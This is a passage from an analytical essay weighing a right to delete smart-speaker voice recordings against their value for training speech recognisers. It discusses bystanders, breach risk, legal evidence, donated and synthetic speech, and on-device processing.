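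Nobody seems to have published deletion rates by age, accent or disability, so it is unclear whether individual choices would remove far more recordings of some groups than of others. A legal rule could, because companies need a parent's consent to train on American children's speech. If few parents give it, a company will lose nearly all its recordings of children and keep those of adults. The FTC called Amazon's recordings of children "a valuable database" and objected that Amazon had profited at the expense of their privacy. In its statement, the FTC didn't weigh the benefit to children of a speaker that understands them.

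### Arguments for a deletion right and the best objections

At home, people expect to choose who hears them. When a company keeps a recording, it gains part of that choice, because it can decide years later who listens to the recording or what to build from it. A right to delete the recording lets the speaker take that choice back.

Amazon says it tells customers what it does and lets them delete recordings or decline to save them, a position the court in Garner partly accepted. A legal right to delete would still protect customers if a company removed the delete option, as Amazon removed the setting that kept recordings off its servers, and a regulator could punish a company that ignored the right. A better default would do more for people who don't know about the recordings, roughly half of owners in Malkin and colleagues' 2019 survey, because a right to delete wouldn't help them.

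Notice and opt-out do even less for bystanders, who usually get neither. The best objection to giving bystanders a deletion right is that it is hard to verify who is asking. As with the dinner guest, this is a good reason to be careful about deleting recordings of ordinary requests to the device, but a weak reason to keep recordings from false wakes.

Deletion also limits what a thief can steal. At the Garner rate of 240 recordings a month, a speaker that keeps everything has 14,400 after five years, while one that deletes after 28 days never holds more than about 220. Most recordings are requests for music and timers, which are of little use to a thief, and a company could argue that good security protects everyone without erasing anything. But neither the customer nor the company can easily tell in advance which few recordings would do harm.

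The company may also find new uses for old recordings. Someone who asked Alexa for the weather in 2018 could hardly have expected the clip to help build a synthetic voice. But some unplanned uses are good. Old recordings might later help a recogniser understand people with Parkinson's disease, and strict deletion would prevent that unless the company asked for consent again. Asking account holders again seems a modest burden, but the company has no way to contact a guest.

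Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Whittaker that people should be free to talk without fear of technology documenting everything they say. If they worry about being recorded, they may avoid discussing an illness or criticising an employer, even at home. This is plausible, but there is little evidence that it happens in homes. The concern is also a better argument against recording than for deletion. Deletion cannot restore a conversation that someone avoided near a microphone, and a promise to erase recordings later will reassure people only if they trust the company.

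Deletion can destroy evidence like the Echo recordings that a judge ordered Amazon to hand over in the New Hampshire murder case. Courts can order a company to preserve particular recordings once a case begins, but the company may already have deleted them under a short time limit. Society accepts the same loss for almost every other conversation at home, since nobody requires families to record themselves in case of a crime. People suing the company may also need its recordings to prove that it made them unlawfully. A log of the date, length and cause of each false wake would preserve some of that evidence without keeping the speech.

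Cost is a stronger objection to removing speech from trained models than to erasing files, but a company can avoid most of that cost by waiting until it trains the next version of the model. Finding every stored copy can also be expensive, mostly because the company chose to make so many. Deleting recordings automatically after a set time would avoid much of the work of handling individual requests.

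### Compromises between keeping and deleting

Several arrangements would keep some of the value of recorded speech while reducing the risk. They differ in who bears the cost.

| Arrangement | What speakers give up | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Short automatic retention | Control over training before the deadline; a long history | Older examples |
| Opt-in or paid donation | Donors' privacy | Money, and speech from people who don't volunteer |
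| On-device processing | Some cloud features | Most real recordings |
| Synthetic speech | Little, unless it repeats real people's words | Accuracy |
| Immediate deletion of false wakes | Privacy in ordinary requests | Examples of its detector's mistakes |
| Storage without training | Protection from breaches and court orders | All training value |

*ILASR* (Chennupati, Rao and colleagues, 2022) describes an Amazon system that trained speech models on Alexa audio and deleted the audio within ten minutes. A larger model transcribed the recordings, so nobody listened to them. Over six months of recordings from 2021, about 180,000 hours, the system reduced word errors by 3% to 7%, and by 20% on tests with new words and phrases. Models that weren't updated gradually became out of date. Recordings from several years ago don't contain this month's new words, so these results favour recent speech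 over a large archive.

However, the system did depend on an archive, because its starting models had trained on 480,000 hours of stored speech, including 120,000 hours transcribed by people. The experiment shows that a company can keep a good recogniser current without storing more audio, but not that it could have built one this way. Training without storing the audio also protects customers against a breach far better than it protects them against having their speech used in training. Someone who deletes a recording the next morning is too late to keep it out of training, and the company no longer has the copy that most approximate unlearning methods need.

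A longer delay could address both concerns. For example, a company could hold recordings for 28 days, the median limit that owners chose in Malkin and colleagues' survey. It could then train only on those that nobody had deleted, and erase the audio afterwards. Customers would have four weeks to object before training, but the recordings would also be exposed to theft and court orders for four weeks instead of ten minutes. Guests who never learned they had been recorded would still miss the deadline.

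### Donated and purchased speech

The most successful donation programme is the Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois, which records volunteers with speech impairments. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon et al., 2025) describes a contest that used about 415 hours of recordings from 524 people with Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome, cerebral palsy, stroke or the motor neurone disease ALS. The best public model without fine-tuning, a version of Whisper trained on 680,000 hours of general audio, had an error rate of 17.8%. The winning team fine-tuned another public model on the donated speech and reached 8.1% on speakers who weren't in the training data.

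The training portion was only 290 hours, less than 0.05% of what Whisper had used. This supports the claim that the right speech is very valuable, but weakens the claim that companies need to keep everyone's recordings to get it.

The benefit has also reached commercial products. The Speech Accessibility Project (2025) reported that the donated speech had improved Microsoft's recogniser on production data. A Microsoft employee said the training aimed to help people with non-standard speech without making the system less accurate for others. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta also belong to the coalition that receives the data. In Zoom's own test on the project's recordings, its recogniser had an error rate of 5.7%, while seven systems from other companies ranged from 12% to 22%. The Speech Accessibility Project (2026) has since announced a second, larger competition.

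Donated speech also has gaps. People with Parkinson's supplied 73% of the training audio in the first contest, and volunteers recording for a university don't sound like a family talking over a television at home. Recruiting volunteers also takes time and money, which a company saves by using its customers' recordings.

Making training opt-in for ordinary customers, as Apple did for Siri audio, is cheaper but may produce less data. If only one customer in ten agreed, everyone's error would rise by 58% under the formula in the illustration. For a company that already has hundreds of thousands of hours, Chen and colleagues' results suggest a much smaller effect. A more likely problem is that the people who agree won't be typical of all customers. The company could then pay for speech from underrepresented groups.

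Paying people for recordings doesn't remove the risk of a breach. In September 2025, the app Neon paid people to record their phone calls and sold the recordings to AI companies. It reached second place among free iPhone apps within about a week. Gizmodo reports that TechCrunch journalists then found a flaw that exposed users' phone numbers, recordings and transcripts to nearly anyone. Neon's founder, Alex Kiam, said the servers were down while the team fixed the flaw and audited security. The OECD's *Controversy Over Neon App Selling User Call Recordings for AI Training* (2025) lists identity theft and voice fraud among the risks. A similar scheme for smart speakers would also record everyone in the room while paying only one person.

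### Synthetic voices and simulated rooms

Synthetic speech can replace some real recordings but not most of them. *How to Leverage Synthetic Speech for LLM-Based ASR Systems?* (2026) reports an error rate of 8.7% when all the training speech was real and 8.5% when synthetic speech replaced 30% of it. The error rate was 9.3% when half the speech was synthetic and 10.3% when 90% was, not much better than the 10.9% before any of this training. These results suggest that if users deleted a random 30% of recordings, a company could fill the gap with synthetic speech and lose almost no accuracy.

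Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have*, tried the harder case, in which privacy rules make real recordings scarce. After training on 54 hours of synthetic calls to a bank, their best recogniser had an error rate of 20.2%, compared with 9.5% after 54 hours of real calls. With a slightly simpler training method, adding real calls to the synthetic ones had this effect:

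| Real calls added | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.1% |
| 5 hours | 15.5% |
| 10 hours | 14.0% |
| 54 hours | 12.6% |

The first five hours, which a company could collect from a few dozen consenting callers, gave more than two thirds of the improvement. The same method with the 54 real hours alone gave 10.8%, so by then the synthetic speech was making the recogniser worse. *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a similar pattern for Indian English. With three real examples, adding 500 synthetic ones cut the error from 19.5% to 16.8%, but from about eight real examples onwards, the real speech alone worked better.

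Another limitation of the synthetic bank calls is that they reuse real callers' words. Kumar and colleagues made them by having software read out transcripts of real calls, which hides only the callers' voices. That wouldn't satisfy a dinner guest who wants a company to delete a remark about diabetes. Invented conversations would avoid the problem, though they might sound less like real ones.

Simulation works better for room acoustics than for voices. When Saini and colleagues compared real and simulated office echoes, the average error rates were 29.0% with the real echoes and 27.7% with the simulated ones. Companies can therefore test how a recogniser handles distance and echo without recording in people's homes. Synthetic children's voices are much less reliable for testing. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, a recogniser trained on synthetic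 children's voices had an error rate of 2.1% on other synthetic children's voices and 16.4% on real ones.

Simulated surroundings help with training but don't fully replace real ones. *RealClass* (2025) reports an error rate of 26.2% after training on simulated classrooms, 21.1% after training on real ones, and 20.0% after training on both.

### On-device processing, false wakes and storage without training

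On-device processing prevents the company from building a central archive, though customers might lose newer features that need the cloud. Federated learning could recover a little of the training value that an archive would provide. Combined with donated speech and simulated room acoustics, on-device processing looks more practical than it did when the Snips developers had to work without their users' recordings.

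Deleting false wakes immediately, as the EDPB recommends once a company finds them, would barely affect general speech recognition. They are about 1% of recordings in the Garner evidence, and in the illustration a random loss of 1% raises error by 0.2%. The wake word detector would be affected more, because its own mistakes are the best examples of what it should ignore. Companies could replace some of these examples with dictionary tests like Schönherr and colleagues', or ask customers to donate a false wake when the app detects one. However, a company can delete only the false wakes it recognises.

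Storage without training suits a customer who wants to replay old requests or keep a child's early questions but doesn't want to help build a product. The company can't train on the recordings but still has to pay to store and protect them, so it has little reason to offer this option unless customers or regulators insist. It may be the worst of these compromises for a guest, because the host keeps a recording of the guest's voice that a thief or a court could still obtain, and the recording doesn't help improve speech recognition for anyone.
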